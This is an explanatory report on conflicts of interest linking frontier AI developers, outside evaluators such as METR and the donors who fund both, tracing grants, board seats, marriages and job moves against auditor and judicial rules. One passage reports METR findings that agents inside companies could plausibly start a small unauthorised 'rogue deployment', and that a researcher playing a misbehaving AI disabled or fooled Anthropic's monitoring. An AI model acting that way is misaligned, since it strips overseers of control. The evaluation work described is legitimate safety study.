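# Shared donors and investors behind frontier AI developers and the groups that evaluate them

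## Developers, evaluators and the donors they share

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Evaluators are outside organisations that test these models or review the developers' claims about their safety. Most evaluators are new, and many depend on donations. A handful of donors supply much of that money, and some of them have also backed a developer, own part of one, or have relatives who work at one. People in the field disagree about whether these ties bias the evaluators' findings, and about how much it matters if outsiders suspect that they do.

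OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often in these ties. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation still owns a large stake in the company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

### What an evaluator does

An evaluator's usual job is to test a model before its release. The developer provides an API, a connection through which the evaluator's software can send the model tasks and collect its answers, and the evaluator scores how far the model gets at tasks such as breaking into a computer network. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an evaluator with only API access cannot see how the developer uses the model in-house, or how well the developer monitors the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside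 the company.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit, is probably the best-known evaluator. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside a small research nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, the team announced its departure in September 2023 and took its present name that December. Its early work was limited by today's standards. The team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before release, but could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities and never had the version that OpenAI released. A confidentiality agreement covered all of this work. METR later asked people not to call it an audit, because these were "informal pilots" and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

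By 2026 METR had much more access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that looked for it. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Charnock and colleagues note that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access of this sort.

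Apollo Research, a London group founded in 2023, tests models for deception, including whether they pursue goals they hide from users. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, is an evaluator in a looser sense. It runs benchmarks and publishes data on how fast AI is advancing, and governments and newspapers rely on its data.

### Why anyone should check the developers

Most developers publish their own test results, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately secret, and the rest take an expert to interpret. Publishing everything would help thieves as well as critics, so someone outside the company has to examine the confidential material and report back. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a cautionary case, in which the manufacturer did too much of its own certifying and commercial pressure overrode safety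 concerns.

The paper also makes an economic argument. Being careful costs a developer money, while a careless developer can make the same promises for less, and customers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay extra. Outside checks would let the careful developer prove that it is careful. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI are among the paper's many co-authors, so one would expect it to favour more work for evaluators. But the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, concedes much of the case. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) credits outside assessments with adding "robust methodological independence", though only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developers.

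A developer that grades its own model has a conflict of interest because it has a financial reason to favour one conclusion, whether or not it acts on it. Jobs and personal relationships can also create conflicts of interest, and evaluators can have them too. Financial auditors, who have dealt with this problem for much longer, distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if she is unbiased, and independent in appearance if she has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that. She can have either without the other. For example, she may own shares in a client and still audit it scrupulously. Appearance has its own rule because the public can check whether an auditor owns shares in a client but not whether she is biased. METR made the same distinction in a statement for Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say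 they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, saying that it had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

### Why the money comes from donors

In most industries the company under inspection pays the inspector, and some AI evaluations work the same way. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worry that if a developer can choose its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because a lenient evaluator gets hired again. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities and could switch agencies if they did not get a top grade. Bundles of risky mortgages received the highest ratings. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar warning from Enron and Wirecard, where auditors missed fraud while relying on a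 few large clients for most of their revenue. An evaluator of frontier AI would have fewer potential clients than almost any accounting firm.

There has also been little demand for paid evaluations, because developers that did not want an outside evaluation could usually go without one. That is starting to change. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California's September 2026 law sets up a register of approved evaluators but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, does not require developers to use them.

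Taxes fund some testing, including that of Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both examine models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do all the testing, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with the industry. Brundage and colleagues would also prefer that no single institution handle all AI oversight. Private evaluators receive a little public money. METR lists the British institute among its supporters and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

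Philanthropy filled the funding gap. Cari Tuna, one of the largest donors in the field, explained why in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, saying that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable but no comparable incentive to make sure it is safe. The sums have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a donor collaboration housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, with about $17 million going to METR. METR calls this its first funding on an institutional scale. Less than two years later, in August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months.

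Evaluators funded by donations still depend on developers for access, which grants cannot buy. METR refuses developers' money but uses large amounts of free model access from them, and it can examine their internal systems only with their permission. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators in general as dependent on the companies' goodwill for access.

### The donors

Many of the early donors came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Its members took the dangers of advanced AI seriously when few others did, and the movement supplied money and staff to the first AI safety organisations.

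The largest fortune involved belongs to Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They have given away more than $5 billion through their private foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff. They are advised by Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that they helped create and that Tuna chairs. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity that researches where donations do most good, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It was called Open Philanthropy for most of its history, and took its current name on 18 November 2025 to mark its shift from serving one main donor to advising many (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

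The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 and has received most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Part-time recommenders review the applications. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder, so the field's two best-known donors now partly share a grant process.

Money often reaches an evaluator through an intermediary. One route is regranting, in which another organisation passes a donor's money to its final recipient. This can be routine. METR's *Why donate?*, for example, recommends giving through the website every.org, which collects the gifts and re-grants them to METR in batches. Another route is a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the money should go. In the United States, the charity's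 public tax return lists its grants without tying them to particular account holders. Anyone tracing an evaluator's income may therefore find only the intermediary's name.

### How few they are

In October 2025, a month before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it and Good Ventures accounted for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and that other donors could "correct our blind spots". It also estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, which implies a total for AI safety of very roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024.

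The post gave no percentage for its own share. The best recent numbers are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running tally by Manifund, a platform for AI safety donations. Its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
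| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the money in 2025 and about 54% in 2026. Both percentages are uncertain because Manifund calls many of its entries best guesses and counts some dollars twice, and Coefficient Giving's public database, the basis for the 2025 figure, omits some of its grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. One of the new grants, $68 million over three years, went to Epoch AI.

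Coefficient Giving's share is falling while the amount it gives more than doubles, because other funders are growing even faster. The biggest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in a developer. Without it, Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 goes back up to about 62%. Funding is only slightly less concentrated when counted by donor instead of by the organisation that signs the grant. In the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round. He and his wife may therefore be supplying more than half of the field's philanthropic money.

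Many of the strongest grantees want no more than a minority of their income from any single source, according to Coefficient Giving's October 2025 post. If a group will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, every dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, so a shortage of other donors limits how much Good Ventures can give. New donors would ease that limit, but they would do less to correct blind spots in grantmaking if they all took advice from Coefficient Giving, which offered in the same post to build grant portfolios for them. Transformer, which disclosed that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, made a similar point about Anthropic's newly rich employees.

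These totals cover AI safety as a whole, and an individual evaluator's funding can be quite different. METR's published list of supporters has more than a dozen people and institutions, including SFF and Longview but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving.

### The kinds of link

A donor, a developer and an evaluator can have ties to one another in several ways:

- A grant with a board seat: a funder gives a developer money and gets a say in running it, as Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI in 2017.
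- A family tie: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic himself.
- A donor's shares: Tallinn, like Moskovitz and Tuna, invested in Anthropic and also pays for AI safety work, so a rise in the company's value can enlarge the fortune behind the grants.
- Staff giving: people who work at a developer donate to the groups that examine it, or to funds that support those groups. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.
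- An endowment holding: a foundation pays its grants out of invested assets, its endowment, and those assets include a piece of a developer or of a company that owns one.

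## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, to be paid in three yearly instalments of $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy published these terms in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. Open Philanthropy stressed that the grant was not an investment and gave it no shares. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also describes the grant on its website.

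### A grant for influence

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy made this proposal instead. The money was "general support", which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" what Open Philanthropy could achieve as a partner.

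Open Philanthropy expected a few industry labs to have an outsized effect on how advanced AI turned out, and it wanted to be close to one of them. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risks. It was right about OpenAI's importance. It disagreed with OpenAI's founding idea that AI should be spread as widely as possible, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret, and it hoped both organisations would learn from debating these disagreements.

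In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research nonprofit (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). This was an eighth of the amount it recommended for OpenAI. A funder and its critics can read the results of research, but a funder that pays for influence gets private conversations and a board vote, and may never know whether OpenAI would have done the same things anyway.

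Influence also makes a funder answerable for what the recipient does. Open Philanthropy explained in a footnote that it avoids providing too much of any group's budget, partly because outsiders may then hold it responsible for the group's actions. OpenAI had plenty of other money, so Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share. But a funder whose executive director helps govern an organisation bears some responsibility for it, whatever the size of the grant.

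### What a director can see and do

Directors can question executives in confidence, examine internal plans, vote on major changes to the organisation, and replace the chief executive. No evaluator has that much power over a developer. But a director has only one vote, depends on executives for much of what she knows, and usually cannot make what she learns public. She also owes loyalty to the organisation, even if a funder got her the seat.

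Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), more study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. For a short time he had a large share of the votes. When Elon Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed four directors, and Karnofsky was the only one who had not co-founded it.

Karnofsky was also running one of the main funders of AI safety work. A researcher who wanted to criticise OpenAI might therefore have had to ask one of its directors for a grant. Open Philanthropy's write-up did not address this problem.

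Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, and that it had discussed the grant with them. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers it consulted, or whether anyone had recused themselves from the decision.

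### Karnofsky's departure

The Amodeis were among a group that left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, stayed on OpenAI's board into 2021. He resigned that autumn, citing the potential conflict with his wife's new company, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. John Loeber compiled the timeline from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI put out no press release about the resignation, and Loeber could not find the exact date.

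If Loeber's dating is right, Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board for most of a year while his wife was building a competitor. The overlap may have been shorter, because Loeber relied partly on the list of directors on OpenAI's website, and he had found OpenAI publishing contradictory lists in 2019.

The conflict may have arisen before the Amodeis left. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Willison in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, then left to form Anthropic when that failed. Karnofsky was on the board at the time, and the senior scientist was apparently his brother-in-law.

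### Toner and McCauley

OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner was joining the board, and introduced her as director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. CSET started in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky invited Toner to take his place at OpenAI, according to Wikipedia's article *Helen Toner*.

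Loeber assumed that Open Philanthropy had bought a permanent seat and passed it on to her. A commenter on his timeline replied that the deal had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended a successor but not imposed one. The commenter is probably right about the succession, since the 2017 write-up describes a three-year grant and a board seat for Karnofsky, with no right to choose his successor.

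Another director, Tasha McCauley, had a looser tie to Open Philanthropy. She and Toner both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Loeber says got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. He thought this made them likely to vote together, and he worried about Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic, but he did not accuse either woman of acting on a conflict of interest. Advising a grant recipient is much weaker evidence of dependence on the funder than working for one, as Toner did.

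These ties mattered more as the board shrank. Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023 and the remaining directors did not replace them, so by autumn Toner and McCauley held two of six seats.

### The paper and the firing of Altman

In October 2023 CSET published a paper, co-written by Toner, that praised Anthropic's approach to safety and implicitly criticised OpenAI's. Altman objected to it. On 17 November four of the board's directors fired him: Toner, McCauley, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman returned within days, and Toner resigned at the end of the month.

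Toner said the dispute arose because the board could no longer supervise the company. In her resignation thread, Toner (2023) denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. The dispute could easily be read as a fight between OpenAI and people loyal to a rival's backers, and one investor publicly attacked the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The evidence since then mostly supports her on the causes. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His concerns therefore began long before the paper came out. The directors had also quarrelled for more than a year over matters such as who should fill the empty seats, according to New York Times reporting quoted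 by Willison. The release of GPT-4 in India was another of the board's grievances, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a report on the trial.

The paper still played a part, mainly because of what Altman allegedly did about it. McCauley testified at the trial that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner removed. Toner described years of distrust that came to a head after the paper, in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024). Sutskever's evidence is the most telling, because he disapproved of the paper and at one point supported removing Toner over it, yet he also wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of lying to executives and setting them against each other. The paper therefore probably sped up a break that was already coming.

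Nor could the two directors with ties to Open Philanthropy have fired Altman by themselves. They needed Sutskever and D'Angelo, and Loeber found no such tie for either man. (D'Angelo had a different conflict, since he was developing a chatbot platform that partly competed with OpenAI.)

Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that, according to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic after Altman's removal, and Anthropic at first reacted with "excitement". Sutskever also named Toner as the director who had suggested the merger, which she publicly denied, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Even if her denial is correct, an outsider could reasonably be uneasy that directors with these connections had considered combining OpenAI with Anthropic. In the auditors' terms, their independence in appearance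 was poor, whatever their motives.

### Oversight or endorsement

Some people objected to the grant as soon as Open Philanthropy announced it. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017), it was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman doubted that the money meant much to OpenAI, which already had rich backers. He concluded that OpenAI was really getting the public endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

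He may have underestimated the money. OpenAI later said that Musk had given it less than $45 million and other donors about $90 million. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk, Altman Reignite Feud as OpenAI Reshapes Under New Foundation* repeats these figures. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's full $30 million, Open Philanthropy provided more than a fifth of all donations.

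That raises a different objection, that a safety funder helped OpenAI build powerful AI sooner. Moskovitz has rejected this in comments on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He thinks OpenAI was effectively certain to start even without the grant. It would probably have raised its next round earlier and set up its for-profit company sooner, he wrote, or the original backers would have given more. He even hoped the grant had slowed things down. His critics answered that extra money pays for extra experiments, any of which might produce the breakthrough that attracts the next investor. Moskovitz pointed out that the original backers had in theory promised up to $1 billion. They gave a small fraction of that, so OpenAI could not necessarily have relied on them for more.

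There is some tension in his defence, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more plausible it is that it wanted the endorsement. Moskovitz replies that young organisations routinely give board seats to big early funders, and that Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined at all. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out Hoffman's explanation, since OpenAI could have gained credibility from the grant without seeking it.

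Moskovitz said that, on the board, Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what more he could legally share, and he noted that one director's influence is hard to isolate. In 2017 Open Philanthropy put first on its list of follow-up questions whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking, and outsiders still have little evidence for answering that question.

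Altman's firing is the best public test of whether such a seat can restrain a developer, even though Karnofsky had left by then. Independent directors removed a chief executive they distrusted, which a board made up entirely of OpenAI's managers would probably not have done. But Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive quickly began working to bring Altman back, as Fortune recounted. The directors could legally remove Altman but didn't have enough support to keep him out. Moskovitz later cited Altman as an example of how hard it is to remove someone from power without a "smoking gun".

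By then Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. He fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business, according to a New York Times article about him and Anthropic's stock market debut, excerpted by Jacobine (2026).

Christiano, one of the two housemates in the 2017 disclosure, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. He has since returned to OpenAI as a director of the nonprofit that controls it. Open Philanthropy supported the center twice in 2022, the second time with $1.25 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Around the time the center's evaluation team tested GPT-4, the center had Open Philanthropy funding, and Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, sat on OpenAI's board, though neither fact shows that the test was lenient.

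Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment to its board and its safety committee, it said that in his government job he would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

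## Marriages, shared homes and job moves among funders, developers and evaluators

Like Christiano, several other people have moved between funders, developers and evaluators, and some also have relatives at these organizations. The closest tie is the marriage of Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei. For about three years, he helped lead the largest AI safety funder while she was president of Anthropic.

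### Karnofsky and Amodei

In August 2017, five months after disclosing the couple's engagement, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's personal ties to grantees by default and kept the records internal. It required its grant investigators, the staff who research and recommend grants, to list any relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might pose a conflict in their area, and update the list at least once a year. It considered conflicts internally before deciding on a grant, but employees with a conflict did not have to step aside. As a result, for most grants after 2017, outsiders cannot tell who had a personal tie to the recipient or whether that person stepped aside.

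Karnofsky was more open than this policy required. He said he regularly began meetings by mentioning his marriage if he wasn't sure everyone knew about it. He also wrote on the EA Forum that his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares.

Karnofsky's marriage mattered more once he began working on rules for developers. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he would spend about three months, possibly longer, exploring direct work on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards, under which developers would agree not to build or release a model that systematic testing had shown was too dangerous. He hoped to help the Alignment Research Center (then METR's parent), which was already drafting such standards.

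Karnofsky also became an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from his time as Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, disclosed the marriage and a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He was advising an evaluator and helping to direct a major funder while his household owned part of two of the companies that the standards would cover. The couple could have lost money if the standards were strict, or gained it if Anthropic could meet them more easily than its rivals could. METR now lists him as a former adviser.

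Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking but people still thought he did, and that his marriage added to the confusion. He also wanted to get away from the power a funder has over the people around it. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a while.

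A reader, Adam Scholl, replied that the conflict looked more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy, since few people stood to lose as much from a pause in AI development. Scholl asked whether the couple might sell some of the shares. Karnofsky answered two weeks later that his wife did not plan to sell all of them, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. Selling would have meant giving up votes in how Anthropic is run, which is a reasonable argument for keeping shares. But Scholl was worried about the money, and she would still have a financial interest in the share price whatever her reason for keeping them.

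Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the move, and Mathews and Goldman reported it the next month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. Such policies commit a developer to look for early signs of dangerous abilities and to have protections ready before they arrive. He had written about the principles behind such voluntary commitments while at Carnegie, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

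In one way this was an improvement, because an Anthropic employee is plainly not a neutral party, while a funder's strategist or a think-tank scholar can easily seem like one. But he now helps write the commitments that outsiders use to judge Anthropic, and one of those outsiders is METR, which he used to advise.

### Other moves

Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while working at Open Philanthropy. He stepped down in May 2024 to concentrate on Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. He later explained that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy work. This puzzled some commentators, who thought the board seat was the more important job and that Anthropic supported most of the policies in question.

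Anthropic's board was small at that point, with only four members before Kreps arrived: Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei, Muehlhauser and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Until a few weeks earlier, three of the four directors had been Karnofsky's wife, his brother-in-law and his colleague. Muehlhauser may have been an excellent director, but Razavi, an investor, was the only board member with no connection to the founders' family.

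Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years on the team that investigated the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, and had written reports on whether AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described his new job as helping to design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. He disclosed that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

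Ajeya Cotra moved from a funder to an evaluator. She led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024, helped with its AI strategy in 2025, and now assesses loss-of-control risks at METR, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. METR does not list Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, among its supporters, so she did not join a group that depends on her old employer. While she led the safety programme's grants, she was also on the board of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, as Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* shows. That overlap was harder to defend, because a rival applicant might reasonably have wondered whether Redwood had an advantage.

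Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and later returned to OpenAI. In between, he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, then left the trust in April 2024 to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For part of 2023 he was both an Anthropic trustee and the head of METR's parent organisation.

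These ties are unsurprising in a field that had only a few hundred specialists until recently. Evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people learned about the models at a developer or at a group funded by the same few donors. Their experience is also useful, because someone who has worked at a developer knows which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. But a job someone hopes to get can create as much of a conflict of interest as one they used to have. Anthropic pays far more than a nonprofit can, and a grantmaker or evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Nothing public suggests that Carlsmith or Karnofsky softened any work for that reason, but disclosure rules that cover only past employers and present relatives would not catch it if someone did.

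### Anthropic's trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people with the power to elect most of Anthropic's directors. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2026). Its membership has changed almost completely since 2023.

| Trustee | Main post while a trustee | Time on the trust |
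|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
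| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution | since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard University | since October 2026 |

All of the first five had some link to effective altruism or its main funder. Robinson came to run the movement's central organisation. Bahl's charity, which works on health in poor countries, had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began. Matheny was the founding director of CSET, a think tank started with Open Philanthropy's money. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy for years.

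Matheny gave up his role overseeing Anthropic in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Leaving also spared him a second conflict the following year, when RAND, which he led, shared Audacious Project funding with its partner METR, a group that tests Anthropic's models.

The newer trustees come from government, think tanks and universities. Anthropic (2026) introduced Bernanke as a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Nobel laureate in economics. Stubbs is an astrophysicist. His appointment left one seat vacant, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is now much less reason to worry that the trust is a closed circle of EA donors and friends. But only a few of the new trustees have worked on AI risk, and none for as long as Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust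 looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

Stubbs had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to Claude and other models. He joined the trust less than three weeks after the faculty announced that he was stepping down as its AI adviser, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The connection is mild, since selling a product to a university gives a company little influence over it.

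Cuéllar's case is more serious. He was president of Carnegie when Karnofsky went there in 2024, and Karnofsky's announcement praised him for taking AI risk seriously. He joined the trust in January 2026 and was due to return to Stanford that summer. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees are supposed to be independent of the company's managers, so if he discussed the job while still a trustee, he had a conflict of interest during those talks.

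The Amodeis' position makes the trust's independence more important. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, the board had six directors and an empty seat in early October. Shareholders had elected three of the directors, including both Amodeis, and the trust had elected the other three. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines. The trust could prevent such ties by filling the empty seat, which would be its fourth.

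### What auditors and judges may not do

No law on family ties covers AI evaluators in general, but auditors and judges have detailed rules, and it is easy to see how these would apply to evaluators.

Under Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an accounting firm is not independent of a client if anyone who works on the audit or can influence it has a spouse who owns shares in the client. The same applies if they have a close relative in a top job at the client, and the rule lists president as one of those jobs. Section 455 of the US judicial code similarly requires a federal judge to withdraw if her spouse owns even one share in a company before the court, and the parties cannot agree to let her stay.

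Under these rules, Karnofsky could not have audited Anthropic or judged a case against it. Either his wife's shares in the company or her job there would have disqualified him, and her OpenAI shares would have disqualified him from auditing or judging OpenAI too. METR's disclosure of the marriage was honest and useful, but in these professions disclosing a tie this close does not remove the disqualification. It is less clear whether the auditors' rule would have applied to him as an unpaid adviser, because that would depend on whether he could influence METR's work on either company.

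The judges' law covers a spouse's brother, so Dario Amodei's position alone would disqualify Karnofsky. The SEC's list of close relatives, however, includes siblings but not a spouse's siblings. An auditor in that situation is instead subject to a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt her impartiality.

For both judges and auditors, friends and housemates fall under a general test. A judge can disclose a friendship on the record and continue with the case if the parties consent, but auditors have less freedom. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its partners had become too close to executives at clients, one through friendship and the other through a romance. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei at the time of the OpenAI grant, but a careful auditor would have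 handed the decision to someone else.

METR has acknowledged friendships between its staff and other people in the field, and it has worked from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. Either profession's standards would normally require disclosure at most for sharing an office or having friends at a developer. A close friendship with the person responsible for the model under test calls for more, and the simple remedy is to give the work to a colleague.

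Most of the job moves would be allowed. A client's former employee can join the audit firm but must stay out of any audit that covers her time at the client. Christiano had left OpenAI two years before GPT-4's release, so he would probably have met that condition when his center tested the model, provided he no longer owned OpenAI shares. His seat on Anthropic's trust would have been a bigger obstacle to evaluating Anthropic, because an auditor cannot help govern a client. Cotra's move from a funder to METR breaks no rule of either profession. In the other direction, a firm loses its independence if a member of its audit team takes a senior financial job at the client within about a year. No similar waiting period applied to Cuéllar.

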